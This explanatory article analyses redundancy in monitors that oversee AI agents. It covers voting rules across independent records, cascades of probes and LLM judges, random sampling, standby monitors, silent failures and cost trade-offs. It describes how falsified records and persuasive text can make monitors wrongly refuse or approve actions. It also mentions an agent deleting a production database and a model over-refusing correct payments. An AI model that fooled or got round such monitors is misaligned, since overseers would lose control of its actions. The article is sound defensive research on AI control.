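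Accountants have long relied on this principle. A company might pay an invoice only if it matches both the purchase order and the record of goods received, and might separately confirm any change of bank details with the supplier. In all but one of the AI monitor designs that Zanolini reviewed, every monitor receives the same record of the agent's activity.

In one of the further tests, Zanolini chose the settings using data that left out the attacks aimed at one model family. The two-record rule's advantage over the best counting rule shrank to between 3.6 and 5.3 points. Three of the four results were below the five-point difference that Zanolini had set in advance as practically important.

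When a record is false, a single mistaken approval is also enough to get a fraud past the rule, which is how 0.1% of frauds got through. A stricter version requires, for every record, at least two approvals that don't rely on it. It stopped every fraud in the test but blocked 13.2% of correct payments.

### The attack that no rule could survive

Average results under attack do not settle the worst case, so Zanolini had also predicted that the two-list condition would hold for the twelve monitors, but it failed. One attack made ten of them refuse correct payments at least half of the time. The other two both read the invoice, and a false invoice could make them approve a fraud. No rule can tell a correct payment under the first attack from a fraud under the second. Zanolini reports the worst-case result as negative, as the frozen plan required.

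The same problem arises with only three monitors: one language model reads the invoice, another reads the website, and a rule layer compares the payment with the supplier record. If an attacker can make both models refuse, only the rule layer approves a correct payment. Its approval isn't enough on its own, because it would also approve a fraudulent payment if someone had falsified the supplier record. Replacing one of the models with a second rule layer solves this, because two monitors that read different records would still approve a correct payment after any single attack.

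Adding a rule layer to the twelve-monitor set also made the condition hold for every measured attack. The layer compared the payment's fields with the supplier record and contained no language model for text to manipulate. Under the attack that had broken the condition, the approvals now came from monitors reading two different records. The two-record rule blocked 0.6% of correct payments, compared with 5.8% for the best counting rule. Zanolini had preregistered this thirteen-monitor set as a secondary test.

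The rule layer can be wrong if its record is false, so a single rule layer guarantees nothing against unmeasured attacks. An attacker who persuades every language model and falsifies that one record can block correct payments. Withstanding this attack requires three monitors that cannot be persuaded, each with its own independent record. If the attacker can falsify *b* records, it requires 2*b* + 1 such monitors.

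Zanolini concedes that a company with three such rule layers would not need a language model for this task. Language models are useful when the evidence is an e-mail or web page that a fixed rule cannot parse reliably, or when someone has to judge whether a payment makes sense at all.

### Do stronger models remove the problem?

Zanolini then ran parts of the test on larger models, without pre-registration. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and DeepSeek-V3.2 each read the three records in turn. Like the small models, they gave wrong approvals only when they read a false record. A stronger model cannot detect a false record without something to compare it with.

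The rate of wrong refusals varied by model. Attacks developed against the small models never made Opus or Astra refuse a correct payment unless the record itself was false, and Argon wrongly refused only one. In the main group of attacks, DeepSeek refused 45% of correct payments, about as bad as one of the small models, so size alone does not protect a model.

The best voting rule depends on the monitors. For Opus and Astra, every rule that required approvals from readers of two different records, but not all three, made no mistakes. This includes an ordinary two-out-of-three vote among one model's readers. Requiring approvals from readers of all three records blocked 31% of correct payments, because the reader of a false record objects. For DeepSeek, every rule blocked at least about 34% of correct payments, because one attack could make the readers of all three records refuse together.

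Opus had a different weakness: it refused 12 of 40 correct payments when the invoice contained an apparent sign of tampering, even though the payment details matched. The other three models refused none. That caution may be sensible in a single monitor. Under the two-record rule, it does not stop the payment, because the readers of the other records can still approve it.

Attacks aimed specifically at Opus changed 11 of 1,280 verdicts, all of them refusals, after a search that cost about $76, though a better-funded attacker might change more.

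The evidence on wrong approvals is also narrower than it looks from the totals, because all of it comes from one invented payment task. Before testing any attacks, Zanolini rewrote the monitors' instructions because one small model had approved 6 of 20 plain frauds under the original version. Zanolini thinks this rewrite is a plausible reason why wrong approvals stayed so rare. Zanolini also cites experiments by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in which persuasive text made monitors of coding agents let harmful actions pass. In a setting like that, a rule that counts records could approve a bad action.

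### Actions without independent records

Zanolini expects the two-record rule to also work for refunds, purchases, access permissions and changes of address or bank details, as long as the person or agent making the request does not control the records. Zanolini has not tested this.

Other decisions can be checked against only one authoritative record, or none. No second record shows whether an e-mail's tone is appropriate or a contract clause is fair. Tests and a specification can serve as records for a code change, but only for the properties they cover.

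Judgement calls also need more monitors, because correct monitors may disagree about them and the system still has to settle on one outcome. The theory then requires that no *three* listed sets together contain every monitor. If an attacker can compromise one family and one record, the developer needs four families and four records instead of three of each. Zanolini did not measure such decisions.

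Some bad actions are consistent with every record. If a criminal has taken over an employee's account and ordered a payment to a real supplier, the invoice, the supplier record and the website may all match the payment. Catching this requires a check on the request itself, such as a second person's signature.

The PocketOS deletion raises both kinds of question. A cloud provider's records could show whether a storage volume held live customer data, independently of anything the agent wrote. Only the conversation shows whether the user had agreed to the deletion, and all the monitors that read the conversation count as one source. The system could create a second record by asking the user through a channel that the agent does not control. The user's approval may still be unreliable, since the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the dangerous commands they were shown.

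## When is it enough to run a second monitor only part of the time?

A second monitor that reads separate evidence can be slow or expensive, so a developer may want to run it only part of the time. In a cascade, such as Anthropic's two-stage judge, a cheaper monitor checks every action and the expensive one checks only the actions the first flags. The developer could instead run the second monitor on a random sample of actions, or keep it on standby to take over when the first breaks down. Each option costs less than running the second monitor full-time, but misses some of what it would catch.

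### A cascade over a million actions

Suppose an agent takes a million actions, 100 of them bad. A cheap monitor and an expensive one each catch 95% of bad actions, and their errors are independent. The cheap monitor raises false alarms on 5% of acceptable actions, and the expensive one on 1%.

The cheap monitor flags 95 bad actions and 49,995 acceptable ones. The expensive monitor then checks those 50,090 actions, about 5% of all actions, and the system stops an action only if both monitors flag it.

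| Arrangement | Bad actions caught | False alarms | Actions the expensive monitor checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap monitor alone | 95 | 49,995 | 0 |
| Expensive monitor alone | 95 | 9,999 | 1,000,000 |
| Cascade | 90.25 | 500 | 50,090 |
| Cascade with a more sensitive cheap monitor | 94.05 | 1,000 | 100,089 |
| Both on everything, any-alarm rule | 99.75 | 59,494 | 1,000,000 |

The cascade catches fewer bad actions than either monitor would alone. The expensive monitor cancels almost five of the cheap monitor's correct alarms, and it never receives the five bad actions that the cheap one missed. But false alarms fall by a factor of 100. About one in seven of the cascade's alarms is real, compared with one in 600 under the any-alarm rule.

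The fourth row shows how to recover most of the loss. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* notes that the first stage of a cascade can raise many false alarms, because each one leads only to a second check and not to a refusal. In this row, the developer has made the cheap monitor more sensitive, so that it catches 99% of bad actions and flags 10% of acceptable ones. The cascade still cannot catch more than the 95 bad actions that the expensive monitor would catch alone.

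A developer could also reverse the cascade and call the expensive monitor only for actions that the cheap one approves. This gives the same result as the any-alarm rule, since the system already stops any action the cheap monitor doesn't approve. But the cheap monitor approves 95% of all actions, so this avoids only 5% of the calls to the expensive one.

### Overlapping misses help a cascade

Each monitor in the example misses five bad actions. If *M* is the number of actions that both miss, the any-alarm rule catches 100 − *M* and the cascade catches 90 + *M*. More shared misses therefore make the any-alarm rule catch less and the cascade catch more. If the monitors miss the same five actions, both arrangements catch 95. If they have no misses in common, the any-alarm rule catches 100 and the cascade catches 90.

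A cascade therefore wastes the main advantage of a specialised monitor. If the payments specialist from the earlier example ran behind a general-purpose judge, it would never receive the improper payments that the judge approved.

The figure of 500 false alarms also depends on the two monitors' false alarms being independent. If the cheap monitor flagged every acceptable action that the expensive one wrongly flags, the cascade would raise 9,999 false alarms, as many as the expensive monitor alone. A developer can measure this overlap on ordinary traffic, without needing any bad actions.

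### What developers have measured

In several recent cascades, the monitor that needs less computation is an activation probe, a small classifier that reads the internal values a language model computes while processing text. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) describes itself as the first work to put such probes in a cascade with LLM monitors. A probe needs little extra computation because the model has already computed the values it reads. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or about 20,000 times as many.

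Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic work on a filter that stops Claude models from helping anyone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In their final design, a probe scores every exchange between a user and the model, and those with high scores go to a classifier built on a small language model. During a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal. That is about 55,000 escalations and 500 refusals per million exchanges, close to the numbers in the invented example.

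| Design | Relative computing cost | Share of traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for input and output | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two language-model classifiers in a cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| A probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Part of the fall from 150 to 27.8 came from a more efficient second-stage classifier, which alone cut compute by a factor of three. If the stages use *c*₁ and *c*₂ units of compute per exchange and a share *s* of exchanges reaches the second, the average is *c*₁ + *s* *c*₂. In the third design, the first stage used a third as much compute per exchange as the second, but only about 10% of traffic reached the second, so the first stage accounted for 77% of the total. Replacing the first stage with a probe that uses almost no compute cut the total by another factor of eight.

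The effect on refusals is less clear. Anthropic compares the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with 0.38% for its original system. But the version of the older design in this comparison had a rate of only 0.073%, and the cascade without a probe refused less than the final system.

The researchers tested detection on about 7,000 recorded exchanges in which testers had tried to obtain harmful information. The probe alone let harmful answers through in about 1.4% of them. Averaging its score with the small classifier's worked better than averaging the scores of two language-model classifiers, which were more closely correlated. The final system therefore judges escalated exchanges by a weighted average of the probe's and classifier's scores, so a high probe score can keep an exchange flagged when the classifier's score alone would have cleared it. The other 94.5% of exchanges are still cleared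 by the probe alone, and nobody knows how many of them are harmful.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind cascade that divides the work differently. A probe trained to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks approves inputs with low scores and flags those with high scores, and a language model decides the cases in between. The next table compares the paper's main probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fast, relatively cheap model used as an LLM judge.

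| | Probe alone | Gemini 2.5 Flash alone |
|---|---|---|
| Misses: short harmful requests | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Misses: harmful requests in very long inputs | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Misses: harm that emerges over several turns | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| False alarms: ordinary short requests | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms: harmless security questions | 6.7% | 14.1% |

The probe and Flash are each better at something, so combining them could beat both. Kramár and colleagues measure performance with a weighted error rate that counts false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as misses. A cascade that called Flash on about 8% of inputs had a lower error rate than either monitor alone. They also report beating Flash alone at about a fiftieth of its cost. Calling Flash more often than the best setting raised the error rate, so Flash's mistakes must have added more to the error rate than the probe's on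 the inputs where the probe was confident. The larger Gemini 2.5 Pro was a worse second stage than Flash at every level of spending. But most of the uncertainty ranges overlap, so the evidence that the cascade saves money is much stronger than the evidence that it is more accurate.

A set of rules can also serve as the cheap monitor. In *StepShield* (2026), rules decided 74.2% of an agent's steps and passed the rest to an LLM judge, which cut the cost of judging by the same share. When the share of rogue behaviour rose from 1% to 20%, the share of steps sent to the judge rose only from 25.1% to 26.9%. This makes the budget predictable, but it also implies that only about 35% of rogue behaviour reached the judge, compared with 25% of ordinary behaviour. The rules alone decided the rest, correctly or not. At the study's price of $0.0003 per check, judging every step would have cost only about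 $220 more per million steps.

A longer chain of monitors misses more bad actions if each layer sees only what the previous one flagged. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers that monitor the company's internal agents before people respond: activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. If these layers formed such a chain and each independently passed on 95% of the bad actions it received, 81% of all bad actions would reach a person, who could still misjudge them.

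### Spending a fixed budget

In *Combining Cost-Constrained Runtime Monitors for AI Safety* (2025), Hua and colleagues studied how to divide a budget between running monitors and acting on their alarms. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* describes this line of work as using the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a theorem from statistics. The lemma identifies which actions to stop to catch the most bad ones with a given number of false alarms. For each possible set of monitor verdicts, the developer calculates a likelihood ratio, the probability of those verdicts for a bad action divided by their probability for an acceptable one. The system stops the actions with the highest ratios first.

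The million actions from the first example divide into four groups:

| Verdicts | Bad actions | Acceptable actions | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both monitors object | 90.25 | 500 | 1,805 |
| Only the expensive one objects | 4.75 | 9,499 | 5.0 |
| Only the cheap one objects | 4.75 | 49,495 | 0.96 |
| Neither objects | 0.25 | 940,406 | 0.003 |

A ratio of 1 would mean that the verdicts carry no information. The ratio is close to 1 when the expensive monitor clears an action that the cheap one flagged, so that action is about as likely to be bad as an unchecked one, and a cascade is right to let it through. Extra checking would help most with the actions in the second row, which only the expensive monitor flags. But to find them, the developer must run the expensive monitor on another 950,000 actions. Stopping the ones it flags would catch fewer than five more bad actions and cause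 9,499 false alarms, which is worthwhile only if a miss does far more harm than a false alarm.

The compute needed for a check depends on how much the monitor reads. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) shows that the number of tokens processed grows with the square of a session's length if the monitor rereads the whole history at every step. In a session of 100 messages with 500 tokens each, a monitor that reads every message once processes 50,000 tokens. One that rereads everything after each message processes about 2.5 million. Rereading only after every tenth message reduces that to 275,000, but a bad action may be nine messages old before the monitor reads it.

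### Random sampling

Suppose a monitor checks a random share *q* of actions and catches a share *d* of the bad ones it checks. It catches any given violation with probability *qd*. If an agent commits *k* violations, and the monitor's chances of catching them are independent, it catches at least one with probability

1 − (1 − *qd*)^*k*.

With *q* at 5% and *d* at 95%, the probability of catching at least one violation is 4.75% if there is one, 39% if there are ten and 99.2% if there are 100. Sampling can therefore reveal persistent violations, such as an agent regularly copying customer data into its logs. But on average about 20 violations go through before the first catch, so sampling suits violations whose harm is small or reversible.

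Running a second monitor part of the time is not enough when a single act can do irreversible harm. However good the monitor is, the probability that it stops that act can't exceed *q*, the share of actions it checks. Checking 5% of actions would have given PocketOS at most a one-in-twenty chance of keeping its database online, and only if the check had come before the deletion.

The formula also overestimates the chance of detection when the monitor consistently misses the same kinds of violation. If *d* is 95% because the monitor always misses one in twenty kinds of violation, and the agent keeps repeating the same kind, the probability of catching it within 100 violations is 94.4%, not the 99.2% the formula gives. More sampling cannot raise that probability above 95%.

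A developer could also send a random sample of the first monitor's approvals to the second, to find out what the first one misses. In the million-action example, five bad actions remain among 949,910 approved ones. A 1% sample has about a 5% chance of including any of them, and the second monitor would raise around 95 false alarms on it. When bad actions are this rare, a developer can learn almost nothing about the miss rate by sampling real traffic.

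### A standby helps only when someone notices the failure

HPI's *Dependable Systems* (2011), a German university course, defines three kinds of standby. A hot spare receives the same input as the main unit and has its result ready at once. A warm spare is running but receives input only after the system switches to it, and a cold spare has to start up first.

For hardware, a colder spare can be better because it wears less while idle. In an example in ReliaSoft's *Determining the Reliability of a System with Standby Redundancy*, a system has a 60% chance of lasting 1,000 hours with a hot spare, 71% with a warm one and 82% with a cold one. An LLM judge does not wear out, so keeping it on cold rather than hot standby saves computing but does not improve reliability. There is little point in keeping a judge on hot standby, because the developer already runs it and could act on its alarms too.

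Standby needs fewer units than voting. Chalmers University of Technology's *Fault-Tolerant Computer Systems* (2012) states that *f* + 1 units can tolerate *f* failures, whereas a majority vote needs 2*f* + 1. The smaller number is enough only if a failed unit stops producing output, reports its own fault or produces output that is recognisably wrong. A judge that crashes or returns a garbled verdict meets this condition, but one that approves a bad action does not, because a wrong approval looks the same as a correct one.

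Suppose a monitor misses 5% of bad actions when it works and is out of service 1% of the time, during which every action goes through. Its overall miss rate is 5.95%. A standby of equal quality that takes over in nine outages out of ten lowers the rate only to 5.1%, because it doesn't catch what the first monitor misses while working. Two such monitors running all the time under the any-alarm rule would miss 0.35% if they failed independently.

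When someone does notice an outage, stopping the agent until the monitor works again is often a simpler remedy. Similarly, Lundteigen and Rausand's *Calculation of PFD using RBD* notes that repair time adds no risk at an industrial plant if the plant stays shut down during the repair. In its example of a plant that keeps running, each of two safety channels fails about once in 114 years on average, engineers test both once a year, and a repair takes a month. Hidden failures leave the plant unprotected 0.0026% of the time. Disconnecting both channels to repair one adds 0.146%, while keeping the working channel connected adds 0.0037%.

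### Breakdowns that nobody notices

A monitor can also stop working without any outward sign. For example, a software update might change the format of an agent's records so that the monitor reads an empty field and approves everything. Such a fault lasts until somebody tests the monitor or a bad action gets through.

Lundteigen and Rausand derive the expected time out of action. If a component breaks at a constant rate λ, the probability that it has broken by time *t* after a test is 1 − e^(−λ*t*), or about λ*t* when that is small. Averaged over a test interval of length τ, this gives

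average unavailability ≈ λτ/2.

The formula includes a factor of one half because a fault starts, on average, halfway between two tests. The table applies the formula to a monitor that misses 5% of bad actions when working, but silently breaks twice a year and then approves everything.

| Time between tests | Share of time broken | Overall miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 8.3% | 12.9% |
| One week | 1.9% | 6.8% |
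| One day | 0.27% | 5.3% |
| One hour | 0.01% | 5.0% |

With monthly tests, hidden breakdowns cause more misses than the monitor's errors of judgement. Testing daily instead more than halves the miss rate without improving the monitor.

If the developer tests both monitors at the same time, a second monitor helps less than the product of the two unavailabilities suggests, even if the monitors break independently. Both are broken for (λτ)²/3 of the time on average, rather than (λτ/2)², because each is most likely to be broken just before the next test. The time since the last test plays the same role as the difficulty of an input in Eckhardt and Lee's model. With monthly tests, the monitors in the example would both be broken 0.93% of the time instead of 0.69%. Testing them alternately, half a month apart, would reduce this to 0.58%.

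Faults that break several monitors together matter more. In Lundteigen and Rausand's example of three sensors with a majority vote, only 10% of failures have a common cause, but those account for about 87% of the time the system is unavailable. The changed record format would be a common cause of failure for every monitor that reads those records.

Tests also have to be able to find the fault. Yokogawa's *Effects on PFDavg due to changes during the operational lifetime* splits the formula in two for tests that reveal only a share *C* of faults:

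½*C*λτ + ½(1 − *C*)λ*L*,

where *L* is the system's lifetime. Suppose a daily test finds 90% of the faults in the monitor above, and the rest persist until the developer replaces it after a year. The faults that the test can find leave the monitor broken 0.25% of the time, and the others about 10%. Testing every hour would barely change the total, while a wider range of tests could lower it a great deal.

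### Planting known bad actions

Counting alarms reveals some breakdowns but not the most worrying ones. In the million-action example, the cheap monitor normally flags 50,090 actions. If its detection rate fell from 95% to 50% while its false alarms stayed the same, it would flag 50,045. Chance alone moves the count by a couple of hundred, so nobody would notice a drop of 45.

A developer can instead plant harmless test cases that look like bad actions and count how many the system stops. If the detection rate had fallen to 50%, the system would have only about a one in 1,000 chance of catching all of ten planted cases. Distinguishing a 90% detection rate from a 95% rate takes a couple of hundred cases, but planting that many is still far easier than waiting for that many real bad actions.

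Planted cases can test both whether a monitor is running everywhere it should be and whether it would detect a violation where it does run, two questions that *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) separates. A monitor that catches 95% of violations among the agents it covers, but covers only 80% of an organisation's agents, catches 76% overall if violations are spread evenly. Under random sampling, an agent that keeps breaking the rules becomes more likely to be checked at least once, but an agent in the uncovered 20% can break them indefinitely without a check.

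The test cases must therefore enter wherever agents work and pass through every stage. In the example, the expensive monitor catches 95% of the cases the developer gives it directly, but the whole cascade catches only 90%. The system must also discard each planted action before it runs, and the monitors must not be able to read whatever marks the action as a test.

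## What does an extra monitor cost, and can it make a system less safe?

The money spent on a second monitor could instead go toward improving or testing the first. Software engineers faced this choice with N-version programming and disagreed. Hatton (1997), in *N-Version Design versus One Good Version*, concluded that several separately written versions are more reliable than one good version and pay for themselves in the long run, especially where failures are expensive. Sha (2001), in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, doubted this. According to Pike (2009), in *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time*, Sha almost always preferred spending a finite budget on one reliable implementation to spending it on three that vote.

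### One good version or three cheaper ones

The two disagree about how much extra effort improves reliability. Littlewood and colleagues describe Hatton's central idea as a comparison between "ordinary" and "state-of-the-art" software. If voting among three ordinary versions improves reliability more than applying the best methods to a single version, the three versions are better value.

Sha assumed that effort buys more. University of Illinois' *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of course slides based on Sha's own, starts from three postulates: complexity breeds bugs, the last few bugs are much harder to find than the first, and every budget is finite. It expresses the probability that a program runs for a time *t* without failing as

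R = e^(−*kCt*/*E*),

where *C* is the program's complexity, *E* is the effort spent on it and *k* is a constant. When failures are rare, the probability of failure is close to *kCt*/*E*, so a version that gets a third of the effort fails about three times as often.

Suppose one version with the full budget fails with probability *q*, and three versions with a third of the budget each fail with probability 3*q*. If their failures are independent, the majority is wrong with probability

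3(3*q*)² − 2(3*q*)³ = 27*q*² − 54*q*³.

This is lower than *q* only if *q* is below about 4.0% (4.4% under Sha's exponential formula). Three independent versions are therefore more reliable than a single good version when the single version would already be quite reliable.

Shared failures change the result. If a share β of each version's failures affects all three at once, the majority fails with probability at least 3β*q*. If β is at least one third, this probability is at least *q*, so the three versions can never be more reliable than the single one.

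| One version, full budget | Each of three versions | Majority, independent failures | Majority, 10% of failures shared | Majority, one third shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 21.6% | 21.4% | 21.4% |
| 1% | 3% | 0.26% | 0.52% | 1.12% |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.003% | 0.032% | 0.101% |

Experiments with real programs differ on whether a vote among three programs fails less often than one program given triple the effort. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, a majority vote of three cut the average failure rate by a factor of 19, to 37 failures per million inputs. Sha's formula implies that tripling the effort on one program would have cut its rate by a factor of three, to about 233 per million. In the 2026 repetition by Ron and colleagues, the same calculation gives 129 failures for the single program and 131 for the vote. Without the worst program in that experiment, the figures are 58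 and 123, so the single program would fail less than half as often as the vote.

Hatton also expected the advantage of voting to grow as software improved. Littlewood and colleagues found this trend in the 1986 data but the opposite trend in NASA's data, and they cite a simulation in which failures became more dependent as versions became more reliable. They concluded that nobody can be sure diversity is worth its price without measuring how dependent the failures are.

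Splitting a budget is easier to justify for safety monitors than for voting programs, because the any-alarm rule needs only one monitor to be right. If a single monitor with the full budget has a miss rate of *q*, two monitors with half the budget each would miss 2*q* separately and, if they were independent, 4*q*² together. That beats the single monitor whenever *q* is below 25%. Splitting can help only if the monitors share less than half of their misses. The two LLM judges in Yang's test shared about 46%. At that level, splitting the budget would lower a 5% miss rate only to 4.9%, and the system would also have two sources of false alarms.

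Sha's own proposal was to make the second component simpler. Because the formula depends on *C*/*E*, a simple component needs little effort to become reliable. A checker with a twentieth of the main program's complexity and a tenth of the budget fails about half as often as the main program would with the whole budget. The main program, with the remaining nine tenths, fails about 11% more often than it would with the whole budget.

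The slides give the example of a programmer named Joe who is certain to get a slow sorting routine right but has only a 50% chance of getting a fast one right. A fast, correct program earns an A, a slow, correct one earns a B, and an incorrect one earns an F. Joe can run the fast routine, check whether its output is in order, and use the slow one if it isn't. This works because checking that a list is sorted is much easier than sorting it. An AI agent often has an even simpler fallback, which is not to take the action, but it is hard to check when that fallback is needed.

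### What a copied monitor still costs

Sha's objection that splitting a budget among three versions makes each one worse applies to development effort. Copying an LLM judge takes almost no development effort, so each of three copies is as good as the original. Adding a judge from another provider takes nearly as little. The objection therefore mostly doesn't apply to LLM judges, and the remaining questions are how many misses they share and how much they cost to run.

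Computing is the most visible cost. Three judges that read the same record use about three times as much computing as one, although a cascade reduces this. The increase is modest compared with the tripled computers described by Lyons and Vanderkulk, which could grow to six times the original size. But the developer could also spend the money on a larger model or on letting one judge reason for longer, and should compare an extra judge with those alternatives.

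Delay depends on the voting rule. Suppose three judges work in parallel and each answers within two seconds 95% of the time. Under the any-alarm rule, an acceptable action has to wait for all three approvals, which takes more than two seconds in 14% of cases, compared with 5% for a single judge. Under the majority rule, the action can go ahead once two judges approve it, which takes more than two seconds in only 0.7% of cases. These figures assume that slow answers are independent, which they won't be if all three judges call the same overloaded service.

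An extra monitor makes evaluation more expensive because joint misses are rare, so measuring them takes many test cases. Of the 560 bad actions in Yang's data, the rule layer and the Opus judge both missed only seven, which is too few for a precise estimate. The result also applies only to the versions tested, so replacing one of five monitors means retesting four of the ten pairs. Someone has to keep every monitor's instructions, rules and permissions up to date as the agent gains new tools.

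*On the value of redundancy subject to common-cause failures* proposes a boundary that shows designers how much redundancy is worthwhile for a given share of common-cause failures, and adds a cost-benefit analysis. A rough estimate for monitors might assume that one action in 10,000 is bad and that a second judge halves a miss rate of 10%. The second judge then catches five more bad actions per million. At $0.0003 per check, the price in the StepShield study, checking a million actions costs $300. If the judge also adds false alarms on 0.4% of acceptable actions, and each takes a dollar's worth of a reviewer's time, those cost about $4,000. The total is roughly $860 for each additional bad action caught, with more than nine tenths of it spent on false alarms.

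### The reviewer's queue

In a hypothetical company, agents carry out 100,000 actions a day, ten of them bad. Each monitor misses 10% of bad actions and raises false alarms on 0.4% of acceptable ones, the rate that Anthropic reported for its judge. The example assumes that all errors are independent and that a person spends two minutes on every alarm.

| Arrangement | Bad actions flagged per day | False alarms per day | Reviewing time |
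|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 9.0 | 400 | 14 hours |
| Two monitors, any-alarm rule | 9.9 | 798 | 27 hours |
| Three monitors, any-alarm rule | 9.99 | 1,195 | 40 hours |
| Three monitors, majority rule | 9.7 | 5 | half an hour |

Each day, the second monitor finds about one more bad action and adds almost 400 false alarms. The third adds about as many false alarms a day but finds another bad action only about once every eleven days. With three monitors under the any-alarm rule, fewer than one alarm in 100 is real.

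An overworked reviewer can cancel the benefit of an extra monitor. If the reviewer recognises 95% of real alarms when there is one monitor, the system stops 8.6 bad actions a day. With two independent monitors, the reviewer has to recognise at least 86% of real alarms for the system to stop as many. If the monitors' misses overlap, so that the second catches only half of what the first missed, the minimum rises to 90%. A third independent monitor would increase the number of bad actions flagged by less than 1%, so even a small drop in the share of real alarms the reviewer recognises could cancel its benefit.

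The majority rule looks far better here, but its figure of five false alarms also assumes that the monitors raise false alarms independently. If a tenth of each monitor's false alarms occurred in all three monitors at once, the majority rule would produce about 44 a day, still far fewer than the 400 from a single monitor.

### Why industrial plants often use two out of three

False alarms are a similar problem in chemical plants and refineries. An unnecessary shutdown stops production, and stopping and restarting a plant can itself be dangerous. Many shutdown systems therefore use three sensors and act only when at least two detect a dangerous condition.

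Suppose each sensor misses 1% of dangerous conditions and has a 1% chance of reporting danger when there is none. If the errors are independent, a two-out-of-three vote lowers both rates to about 0.03%. With only two sensors, one of the rates would be about 2%, whether the alarm required one sensor or both to report danger. A third sensor also lets engineers take one out for testing while the other two protect the plant.

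Some industries use the any-alarm rule to avoid the extra misses. Popov, Strigini and Romanovsky note in *Choosing Effective Methods for Design Diversity* that nuclear plants commonly use parallel, diverse channels, each of which can trigger a safe shutdown on its own.

A two-out-of-three vote suits sensors because all three measure the same quantity and each is right nearly every time. If AI monitors each miss 10% of bad actions, a two-out-of-three vote misses 2.8%, while two monitors miss 1% if either can raise the alarm. A majority would also overrule a specialised monitor when it is the only one to notice a problem. A developer can avoid some of this with two thresholds: one objection could delay an action or make the agent look for a safer way to do it, and two could block it and call a person. That works when the delay is reversible, but someone still has to decide what happens to an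 action after a single objection.

### When a backup changes the system around it

In all these calculations, adding a monitor changes nothing else. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Sagan (2004) argued that this is often false. After the 11 September 2001 attacks, experts called for more guards at American nuclear facilities, but Sagan warned that more guards could reduce security in three ways.

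An added component can cause a failure that disables all the others, which Sagan calls a common-mode error. In a passage reproduced in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*, Sagan assumes that 40% of an aircraft engine's failures also destroy the other engines, for example through a fire. Let each engine fail on 10% of flights, an absurdly high rate that makes the effect easy to see. With *n* engines, the aircraft is lost with probability

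1 − (1 − 0.04)ⁿ + 0.06ⁿ.

The first two terms give the chance that at least one engine fails destructively, and the last gives the chance that all of them merely stop. The chance of losing the aircraft is 10% with one engine, 8.2% with two, and 11.5% with three, so three engines are less safe than one. Sagan reports that Boeing used this kind of analysis when it chose two engines for the 777.

A second monitor can make a system less safe even under the any-alarm rule, where its approval cannot overturn the first one's objection. It can crash the service on which both monitors run, or give an attacker another program with access to company data. Suppose one monitor misses 10% of bad actions, and a second would catch half of those. If the system approves every action by default when the second monitor crashes the service, the pair is worse than the single monitor once crashes affect more than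 5.3% of actions. If the first monitor misses only 1%, the threshold is 0.5%. A system that stops actions during a crash avoids these misses but halts the agent.

Brooker (2019), writing about large computer systems, gives four conditions for useful redundancy. The first is that the added complexity must not reduce availability by more than the redundancy increases it. The system must also be able to run in a degraded mode, detect which components are healthy, and return to full redundancy afterwards. Monitors often fail the third condition, detecting which components are healthy, because a monitor that wrongly approves everything can look healthy.

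Sagan's second concern was shirking, in which people do less because they expect someone else to do the work. Leveson, Allen and Storey, in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, examine a 1994 accident in which two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over Iraq. The lead pilot mistook the helicopters for Iraqi ones and asked the wingman to confirm. The wingman, who had not positively identified them, replied only that there were two, and the lead pilot treated this as confirmation. There were nominally two checks, but each pilot appears to have relied on the other.

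The remaining effect is overcompensation, where people take more risks because they feel protected. The joint that failed on the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 had two rubber seals, called O-rings, so that the second would hold if the first leaked, but cold weather impaired both. The night before the launch, engineers worried that the cold would stop the first from sealing in time. Four senior managers at Thiokol, which made the booster rocket, had supported a delay. According to Sagan, they changed their minds when a NASA official reminded them of the second seal.

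Overcompensation is especially dangerous when people believe that two checks fail independently. In Yang's test, one judge had a miss rate of 10.5%. A company that assumed independence would expect two judges to have a joint miss rate of 1.1%, and might decide that its agents could safely take about nine and a half times as many risks. Since the pair actually missed 5.2%, the company would then miss nearly five times as many bad actions as it had with one judge.

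### How strong are these effects?

Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, accepted that guards affect one another but replied that Sagan had not shown how much. In Sagan's illustration of shirking, a single guard is 75% effective, and every additional guard takes 15 percentage points off the effectiveness of each, so six guards are completely ineffective. Bunn instead assumed that each new guard multiplies the others' effectiveness by 0.85, and effectiveness no longer fell to zero. The table gives the chance that at least one guard succeeds.

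| Guards | Each loses 15 points per added guard | Multiplied by 0.85 | Multiplied by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

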